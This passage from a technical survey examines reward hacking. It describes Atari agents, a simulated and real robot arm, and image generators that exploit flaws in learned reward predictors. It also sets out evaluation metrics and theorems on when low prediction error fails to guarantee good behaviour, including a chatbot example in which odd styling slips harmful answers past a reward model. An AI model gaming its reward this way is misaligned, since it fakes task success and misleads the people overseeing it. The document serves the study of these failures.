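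The agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In all three games, the published curves, which cover one run per game, show the predicted reward rising sharply while the true score plummets, because the agent has found behaviour that the predictor overrates. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder.

The same predictors had come from successful runs. A likely reason they failed here is that the original agent trained against a series of versions, with new labels correcting each one in the states the agent had recently visited. A new agent trained only against the finished predictor can take a different route and reach errors that no label has corrected.

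The comparison with online labelling supports this explanation. Online training also produced periods when the score dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. But once the agent exploited an error often enough for it to appear in the clips, the judge could mark that behaviour as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen predictors. This is good evidence for these nine games, where a simulated judge could recognise every exploit by its low score. A human judge fooled by the same images as the predictor would not correct it.

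The best-known measurements of this kind of failure come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked a trusted "gold" score as they optimised a less reliable predictor. Luo and colleagues write that the typical sign of overoptimisation in such studies is that the gold score falls while optimisation of the predictor continues. The swapped columns in the table above show this pattern, with success rising from 0.17 to 0.42 and then falling to 0.09.

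Even if training stops at the peak, when success is highest, the robot in the table already opens the wrong drawer 57% of the time. Recent work has changed our understanding mainly by examining the stage before the peak, when the true score is still rising.

### Success and failure rising together

In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues studied the drawer problem with a simulated robot. The robot is instructed to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer moves more than 20 mm further out. The simulator records the drawers' positions, so these measurements don't depend on any reward model.

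The robot uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short sequence of movements remains. After the researchers trained this policy to imitate demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run, using Robometer's predicted probability of success as the reward. Control runs differed only in the reward, which was the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

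| Reward during training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8-billion-parameter version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer as the reward, success and wrong-object failures rose by almost the same amount. The 95% intervals extend about 3.5 points either side, so both increases are clear. With the simulator's reward, success rose at least as much, and the small change in wrong-object failures could be due to chance.

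Luo and colleagues later added three runs with each of these two rewards, for a total of eight each. Wrong-object failures increased more in every Robometer run than in any control run. If the reward made no difference, the probability of such a complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 12,870.

Several checks rule out simpler explanations. The result held for every threshold from 5 to 40 mm for counting the upper drawer as open. Policies trained with the two rewards were about equally far from the initial policy, so Robometer had not simply changed the robot's behaviour more. The difference also remained when successful attempts that opened the upper drawer were included. The share of all attempts that opened it rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's reward.

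Robometer's published recipe also rewards progress along the way, but opening the wrong drawer could still bring a higher return than doing the task. The recipe subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In 4,464 recorded drawer episodes, that probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed 0.6 earlier in those failures, after 236 of the 300 steps on average, compared with 295 for successes. An episode that ends earlier loses fewer points to the per-step penalty.

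The effect was smaller with a second starting policy on a different drawer layout. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. A control reward from the simulator raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. This test is less clean than the first because the policy had already trained on scores from both reward models.

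Luo and colleagues traced the new failures by comparing attempts before and after training with the same random seeds. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned ineffective attempts into purposeful ones, though some pursued the wrong object.

Stopping training earlier would have made the increase in wrong-object failures smaller but would not have prevented it. In these runs, the increase averaged 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose throughout, so someone watching only the success rate would have seen no reason to stop.

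### The same failure on a real robot

The researchers then ran the policies from the first starting point on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, with a cabinet and cameras arranged as in the simulation. They tested three Robometer runs and three control runs in 40 trials each, and tested the initial policy in 120 trials. No policy trained on the real robot.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
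|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures nearly tripled with Robometer. Each Robometer run had 9 to 11 of these failures in 40 trials, while each control run had 3 to 5. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. An earlier trial of the second starting policy found a difference in the same direction, but it had only one run per reward, too few to be conclusive.

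### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC is 0.850, which means that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was only 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Each comparison pairs a success with some failure, so each type of failure counts in proportion to how common it is. The initial policy failed 424 times, with 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. The weights are therefore 72/424 = 0.17 and 0.83, and

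0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Most failures are easy to recognise because the robot barely moves a drawer, and these failures account for nearly all of the good overall AUROC. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across 20,992 attempts by that policy and its trained versions, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813. Its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successes. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures.

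The cause seems to be that Robometer recognises the type of task but not which object the instruction names. When the researchers rescored recorded attempts with an instruction to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average, at 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake.

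Under the formula, wrong-object failures can become more common even when successes score slightly higher. For the initial policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so both should become more common. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts to match the rise in predicted reward during training, the formula gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

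This agreement is encouraging, but the calculation can't be done before training because it uses the reward gain measured afterwards. The formula was also much less accurate for some other rewards. For a classifier trained on the simulator's success labels, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points.

### Predicting the failure before training

In a second, stronger test, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by position rather than colour, so if the cubes swap places, it tends to stack the decoy. The test is whether this wrong stack scores higher than a correct one.

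Before training, Luo and colleagues found that when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position than from the first, whichever cube was there. With a blue decoy, colour affected the scores more than position did. They used these scores to make a prediction for each of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after training |
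|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Wrong stacks increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys in turn | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, three control runs that rewarded only correct stacks eliminated the wrong ones, so the task didn't make the error unavoidable. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to more than 80%. The second arrangement differs from the first only in which cube is where, yet training with the same reward model worked far better there.

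The third arrangement is the most demanding test because the policy makes one choice of position for both decoys. Robometer's scores favour the target's position when the two cases are combined, but a simple version of the formula, applied to each decoy separately, predicts that the near-red decoy will gain on the target. The researchers accounted for the shared choice and predicted the result correctly. The method therefore requires some knowledge of which behaviours the policy trades against each other, and a wrong assumption about that could reverse the prediction.

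Luo and colleagues propose a general check before training, which is to run the initial policy once, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of the wrong behaviour with that of the attempts it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. Two of the nine studies used a corrected reward, which a later section describes. The check's main weakness is that someone must think of a failure before they can label it.

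### One reward model, three outcomes

The drawer experiments also include collapses and a stall. In a more restricted version, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. Training could then concentrate on the few patterns with the highest predicted reward.

Two runs used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others in the same group. The average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 in the first run and from 0.36 to 0.78 in the second. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. With the simulator's reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes, so the selector could learn the task.

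In one PPO run, successes hardly changed, from 4 to 3 out of 32, while wrong-object failures rose from 9 to 24. Training with Robometer could therefore lead to any of the three outcomes on the same task, depending on the starting policy and on how training searched for reward.

Across 26 settings of the restricted version, covering both tasks and two reward models, the formula's predictions closely tracked the measured changes, with rank correlations of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. In the five drawer runs with Robometer, the growth in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures. Five runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these correlations fit the explanation that a failure can become more common without scoring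 higher than success.

Luo and colleagues point out that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) identified the same condition for flattery in language models. If agreeing with the user scores higher than the average answer, mild optimisation makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues confirmed the direction of the effect by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, while the robot experiments tested the effect with full training.

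### Image generators

Image generators have no game score or drawer position to use as the true reward, so researchers have to detect reward hacking by looking at the pictures or comparing several imperfect scores.

Hong and colleagues did both with Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text. Their rewards included HPS, a network trained on people's choices between images, and an object detector that checks for the requested objects. They also tried a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the text, and a combination of HPS and the detector.

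The artefacts depended partly on the reward. HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours and unrealistic scenes. The detector and the vision-language model led to simpler pictures centred on one object. But bent objects, duplicated limbs and merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head, appeared with every reward.

The researchers tracked several other scores during training to measure the decline. The model trained on HPS improved on HPS and on a separate aesthetic score, but got worse at including the right objects and matching the text. Its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Models trained on the detector or the vision-language model improved on their own reward but got worse on human preference and visual quality.

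They also tested whether the rewards gave distorted images lower scores. People labelled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artefact. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance. The aesthetic score did so in only 42%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A reward that is unaffected by distorted hands doesn't directly encourage them, but it does nothing to prevent them if they come with something that raises the score, such as a striking composition.

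HPS training affected realism less uniformly than the pictures suggest. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, it lowered the realism score of the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.547 to 0.475 and raised its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. But it raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter version from 0.355 to 0.452. Training on an imperfect reward can evidently make a weak generator's images more realistic, even if it has the opposite effect on a better one. The smaller model may have gained because its images were much less realistic to begin with, which left more room for genuine improvement.

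Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report a similar conflict that was barely visible early in training. They trained a generator only on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

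Ba and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model is easier to exploit. On two datasets of human choices, CLIP matched people's choices 60% of the time, HPS 73% and HP 88%. They also argue that the best achievable score differs between prompts. If the best score possible for one prompt without exploiting the reward model is 0.7, and training keeps pushing the score towards 1, exploitation is the only way to raise it further. They sampled 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed between prompts. This is better evidence that the best achievable score varies than that the variation leads to exploitation.

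An average can hide images that got worse, so Ba and colleagues measure the share of images that improve on every score and the share that decline on every score. Raising only one score by exploiting a flaw in it therefore doesn't count as success. But this still depends on the scores having different flaws. If none of them is sensitive to duplicated limbs, an image with one can improve on all of them.

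## Does a low prediction error guarantee good behaviour?

A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good behaviour, nor does a high one guarantee bad behaviour. The Reacher predictor trained by Tien and colleagues ranked nearly all test pairs correctly, yet the agent trained on it usually failed. This can happen because a test measures average accuracy over the test data, while an agent looks for the highest predicted reward it can find.

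### What the usual tests measure

The simplest test is held-out error, the average difference between predicted and recorded reward on data not used in training. This test makes sense only if the predictor has the same scale as the true reward. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Researchers therefore usually test predictors trained on comparisons by pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs put in the right order. A rank correlation compares two complete orderings. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 93% gives a correlation of 0.86 and guessing gives 0.

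Researchers also add up predicted and true reward over stretches of play and plot one total against the other. Ibarz and colleagues did this for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Longer stretches hide the timing errors described earlier but reveal small, steady ones. If the predictor overestimates reward by 0.01 per step in one part of a game, the excess is 0.25 over 25 steps but 10 over 1,000.

These measures can be misleading. Consider a game with 1,000 screens, where the agent can go to any screen and stay there until the episode ends after a fixed time. The goal screen gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give 0. One predictor outputs 10r + 5, where r is the true reward, so it predicts 15 on the goal screen and 5 elsewhere. Another is exact on 999 screens but outputs 2 on a screen where the reward is 0.

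| Predictor | Mean squared error | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with r | True reward per step for the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10r + 5 | 25.2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| One mistake | 0.004 | 99.9% | 0.45 | 0 |
| One mistake, on a screen missing from the test data | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

(Pairwise accuracy here counts only pairs with different true rewards.)

An agent trained with the high-error predictor behaves perfectly, while the predictor with the tiny error produces an agent that earns no reward. Measuring the correlation between predicted and true rewards would reveal the second predictor's mistake, because its false reward of 2 is large compared with the single true reward of 1. But if the test data leaves out the screen with the false reward, the predictor scores perfectly on every measure even though the agent still earns nothing.

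### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The first predictor looks bad only because squared error penalises changes of scale and offset that don't affect the best policy. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores all three kinds of change.

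EPIC first removes any shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R with

C(R) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. To see why this works, suppose the reward is pure shaping, γφ(s′) − φ(s), and the average potential is m. The three averages are then γ²m − γφ(s′), then −γm + φ(s), and finally −γ²m + γm. They add up to −γφ(s′) + φ(s), which exactly cancels the shaping.

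EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of test moves and turns it into a distance,

√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. On the robot feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured a distance of 0.68 without the food's location and 0.17 with it, which correspond to correlations of about 0.08 and 0.94.

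For a network that scores only the screen the agent arrives at, the conversion just subtracts a constant. If the true reward also depends only on that screen, EPIC is the ordinary correlation in a different form.

A more obvious test is to train an agent on the predicted reward and measure its true return. But the return may be low because of the learning algorithm, or high only in that particular environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the predictor ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state.

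"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each reward function's distance from the true reward, measured on moves from random play, expert play or a mixture. The last column gives the true return of a new agent trained on each reward function.

| Reward function | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return |
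|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression on recorded rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial method, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial method, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Across the four learned rewards, a small distance was associated with a good return, even when the researchers moved the wall and trained new agents. The adversarial method trains a policy while learning a reward from demonstrations. This policy did well in both versions, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar result with frozen predictors in Atari.

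Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage by hand to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one state on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random play rarely reaches that state and expert play almost never does, so on both kinds of data Mirage looks better than any learned reward. The problem shows up only in data from the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders.

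Their theorem has the same dependence on data. It limits the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward to

16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K has to be large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any move more than K times as often as that move appears in the test data. If one of those policies makes a move that the test data lacks, no value of K is large enough, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

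### Two attempts to improve on EPIC

EPIC pairs states at random, so the network has to score moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network wasn't trained on anything like this, so its output is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample moves that are at least close to possible.

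In a version of Reacher, an agent trained on a regression model had a true return of 82.3, almost the same as an agent trained on the true reward, while one trained on a comparison model had a true return of only 32.8. On random play, EPIC gave the comparison model the smaller distance, 0.165 against 0.182, even though it was the worse model. DARD ranked the two correctly, with 0.064 for the comparison model and 0.050 for the regression model, but it would be hard to predict from such a small difference that one agent's return would be less than half the other's. DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment, and it becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as in many robot tasks with short time steps. Wulfe and colleagues used lists of measurements as inputs and expect images to be harder.

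EPIC distance can also be small for a predictor that leads to bad behaviour when chance causes most of the variation in reward. Suppose each step's reward is a random 100 or −100, whatever the agent does, plus 1 or −1 depending on its action. A predictor that gets the random part right but reverses the effect of the action has a correlation of 0.9998 with the true reward, and so an EPIC distance of 0.01. An agent that maximises the predicted reward would choose the worst action at every step.

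Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by averaging each reward over the possible next states before comparing. The lottery then disappears and only the reversed action remains. One version of their conversion is

c(R) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value function of some fixed policy and S′ is drawn from the states that can actually follow. They then rescale both results to the same size and measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0 to 1, in which 1 means the opposite order and nearly all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5.

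Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. The proofs cover only finite environments, and the distance is harder to estimate in continuous ones. In the continuous Reacher environment, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.9 when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly, with the negated reward furthest away at 1.7 (this version of the distance can exceed 1).

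All three distances require the true reward, which is usually unavailable in tasks that need a learned reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing predictors trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This helps only if the predictors don't share a flaw.

### Looking inside the network

Another way to check a predictor without the true reward is to find out what it responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* did this for networks trained by regression on recorded rewards, which should be the easiest case. Besides computing the pixel-by-pixel saliency maps described earlier, the researchers blurred one region of an Atari screen at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then used hand-altered images to test their guesses about what the networks responded to.

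In one small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which its own block then covered. The network predicting this reward received images from before and after each move. Saliency maps showed that it mostly ignored the earlier image, so it couldn't be checking whether the agent had moved onto the goal. The researchers guessed that it had instead learned to output 1 if no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. When they deleted the goal from the image, the network output nearly 1. When they added a second goal and let the agent reach one of the two, the network output nearly 0. With many goals, its output was strongly negative.

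The researchers then trained agents in a world with two goals. The predictions were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. If the world had contained an object that deleted the goals, agents trained with the same predictor would have gone to it.

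The Atari results are similar. The Seaquest network relied on the score display because the score changes in the same image that earns the reward. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so the network had to track the ball instead. With the Seaquest score hidden, the network's output was noisy, but an agent trained on it still reached a score of 540, which is 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward reached with the score also hidden. With the score visible to both agents, the one trained on the network's output reached 712, or 41% of the other's score.

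Saliency maps can reveal that a reward predictor has learned a wrong rule, but they can't show whether the rule affects the best policy. They treat all changes in output alike, although multiplying every output by ten doesn't change the best policy and swapping the outputs for the two best states can. Several more elaborate techniques for explaining a network's output worked poorly on these predictors. Sensible-looking maps don't prove that the predictor is sound, because they cover only the images someone chose to examine.

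### Does test accuracy predict the result of training?

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where developers compare many reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Language models trained with them using PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.2, compared with about 0.35 for best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Neither figure is precise, because there are only eight models and their PPO results are so similar. The results do suggest that developers can't use the benchmark to pick the best of several good reward models, but they don't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

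*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training. A score based on both accuracy and a check of the reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The first correlation was low partly because all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to compare with the training results. Checking the reasons should also help because a model can take a shortcut, choosing the right answer for a reason that fails on other answers.

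How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the test data. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement in true reward and was a much worse guide to it than other versions of accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark, which tests for individual users' preferences, predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO much better than other benchmarks do.

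A reward model that gives good results under weak optimisation can still fail under stronger optimisation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several ways of training a reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. Three of the methods did about equally well with best-of-N sampling. Under PPO, the results for two of the three quickly got worse because the policy exploited the reward models' errors.

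Even a perfectly accurate reward model may be slow to improve a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if the initial policy's outputs all get nearly the same predicted reward, even if they are ranked correctly. In the formula from the previous section, with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 between the predicted rewards of a good and a bad answer raises the odds of the good one by only about 11%. A less accurate predictor with wider gaps can improve the policy faster. The gaps also depend on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

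Robot reward models have the same weakness. Robometer had a good overall AUROC, but its scores barely separated successful attempts from those that opened the wrong drawer.

### A guarantee, and what it costs

These experiments show that accurate predictors sometimes fail, but they don't show whether enough accuracy would prevent failure. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this question mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In ordinary supervised learning, a low error on enough training data implies a low error on new data from the same source. Training an agent on predicted reward changes the source of the data, because the agent's new policy leads it to different states.

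They consider environments with finitely many states and actions. The data distribution D gives the probability of each state-action pair in the predictor's training data. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper states the definition in terms of three properties:

1. The predictor's average error over D, as a fraction of the range of the true reward, is at most ε.
2. The policy is optimal for the predicted reward.
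3. The policy's regret is below L. Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so it runs from 0 to 1.

For a given ε and L, D is safe if every predictor-policy pair with properties 1 and 2 also has property 3, and unsafe otherwise.

The first theorem shows that if D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe. This is because the error on every pair must shrink as the average error approaches zero, until policies that score well on the predicted reward also score well on the true reward.

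How small ε must be is the difficulty. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of return / range of reward) × (smallest probability of any pair) × L.

The range of return is the gap between the best and worst policies. A rough argument explains most of the formula. If the average error is ε, a pair with probability p can have an error as large as ε/p, because its contribution to the average is only p times its error. The rarest pair can therefore have the largest error. An agent that meets this error at every step accumulates it 1/(1 − γ) times over, and the total has to stay small compared with L times the range of return. (Allowing for errors on both the good and the bad policy gives a 2 in this rough version where the theorem has √2.)

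The most favourable case has a million state-action pairs, all equally common in the data, so the smallest probability is 10⁻⁶. The range of return can't exceed the range of reward divided by 1 − γ, and if it reaches that maximum, the discount factor cancels. For a regret below L = 0.1, the condition becomes

ε < 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ / √2 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸.

A tighter proof could not improve this guarantee much. Suppose the agent can choose any pair and repeat it forever, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A predictor is exact on 999,999 pairs but predicts slightly more than 1 for the remaining pair, which pays 0.9. Its average error is only about 0.1/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷, yet the agent chooses that pair forever and has a regret of 0.1. The guarantee covers average errors up to 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the gap between that and 10⁻⁷ is consistent with the proof that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

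Any system that works from images has far more than a million pairs. The data also never covers the pairs evenly, and if the rarest pair makes up one billionth of the data, the allowed error falls to at most 7 × 10⁻¹¹. No realistic test could measure an average error that small.

### Bad behaviour that the data hardly covers

In practice, a developer first fixes an acceptable error, ε, and then uses whatever data is available. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data.

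The proof constructs a predictor that has a low average error but rewards a bad policy. Suppose the error limit ε is 0.01 and the bad policy's states and actions make up 0.9% of the data. The predictor outputs the highest possible reward on that 0.9% and the true reward everywhere else. No single error can exceed the full range of the reward, so the average error is at most 0.009 of that range, which is below ε. The bad policy gets the maximum predicted reward at every step, so it is optimal for the predictor.

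Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned from many dangerous questions that refusing is good and helping is bad. But a harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost none of them. The reward model can therefore be wrong about one of these styles with almost no effect on its average error. The equivalent in a game would be a fruitless loop on a screen that rarely appeared in the labelled clips.

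Sometimes no data distribution D is safe. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair. With ε = 0.01, that means at least 100 policies. The probabilities in D add up to 1, so at least one of these policies gets no more than 1% of the data, however the developer distributes it.

This result applies more naturally to chatbots than to Atari. All the policies start from the same states, so they must all take different first actions if no two are to share a state-action pair. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so it can't have 100 such policies. A chatbot can begin in a huge number of ways. A robot can too if its movements are divided finely enough, though neighbouring movements may lead to much the same outcome.

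Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test of whether D is safe for training without a penalty. For each environment and L, there is a matrix M such that D is safe exactly when every entry of M·D exceeds ε times the range of the reward. But computing M requires the true reward, the environment's rules and all the deterministic policies with a regret of at least L. Someone who already has the true reward doesn't need a reward predictor, so the test is useful mainly in toy environments.

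### Does a penalty for changing the policy help?

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy (see the previous section), but Fluri and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem. They find that if the data covers every pair and the error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy wasn't already the best choice under the true reward with the penalty. But the data distribution D is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the pairs visited by a worst-case policy. How low depends on the strength of the penalty.

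A similar result holds for the standard method of training language models, which uses comparisons as labels and a KL penalty. Data from the reference policy is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability p, and all other answers have the same predicted reward. To raise the bad answer's probability to one half, the predictor has to overrate it by about β ln(1/p). With β = 0.1:

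| Probability of the bad answer | Overrating needed | Contribution to the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 | 0.0000014 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.07 | 0.000000002 |

As an answer's probability p falls, the mistake needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while that mistake's contribution to the average error falls almost in proportion to p. A penalty therefore protects against small mistakes about rare behaviour but not large ones, and large mistakes are hardest to detect from the average error when the behaviour is very rare.

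### How often does the worst case occur?

The definition of safety covers every predictor that fits the data, including ones that no training run would produce. The proof uses a worst-case predictor that is exact almost everywhere and badly wrong in one small region. Real networks apply the same weights to many images, so their errors on similar images are linked. A network that is accurate on a thousand similar screens will often be accurate on the next one. In PointMaze, the predictor trained by regression had a correlation of about 0.997 with the true reward on random play, and the one trained by comparisons had a correlation of about 0.99. Both produced near-expert agents, although the bound would require much closer agreement.

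Fluri et al. note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they leave open how much worst-case failures contribute to the problems developers see. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, and suggest studying whether particular training methods avoid the worst cases.

The theorems also assume that the policy is perfectly optimal for the predicted reward. A planner that searches widely comes closer to this than an agent trained by trial and error, which may never try an answer it has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing. Training can still reach such an answer in stages, by first making related answers more common.

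A network can fail even if no adversary chose it. It only has to overrate one bad behaviour that the agent can find, and the agent's training searches for behaviour the network rates highly. If there were 1,000 bad behaviours and each independently had a 0.1% chance of scoring above the best good one, the chance of at least one such error would be 63%. Errors in a real network aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Ordinary training produced both the spinning Reacher arm and the failures of the frozen Atari predictors.

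These cases show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often, because researchers tend to study and publish striking failures. To measure the frequency directly, researchers could train many networks on the same data from different random starts, keep those that reach the same held-out error, and train agents against each one with several algorithms until the predicted reward stops rising. They would then report the share of agents whose regret exceeds L, and how that share changes with the held-out error and with the amount of data on known bad behaviours. Weak optimisation would make the networks look safer than they are, so the agents would need to train for far longer than usual.

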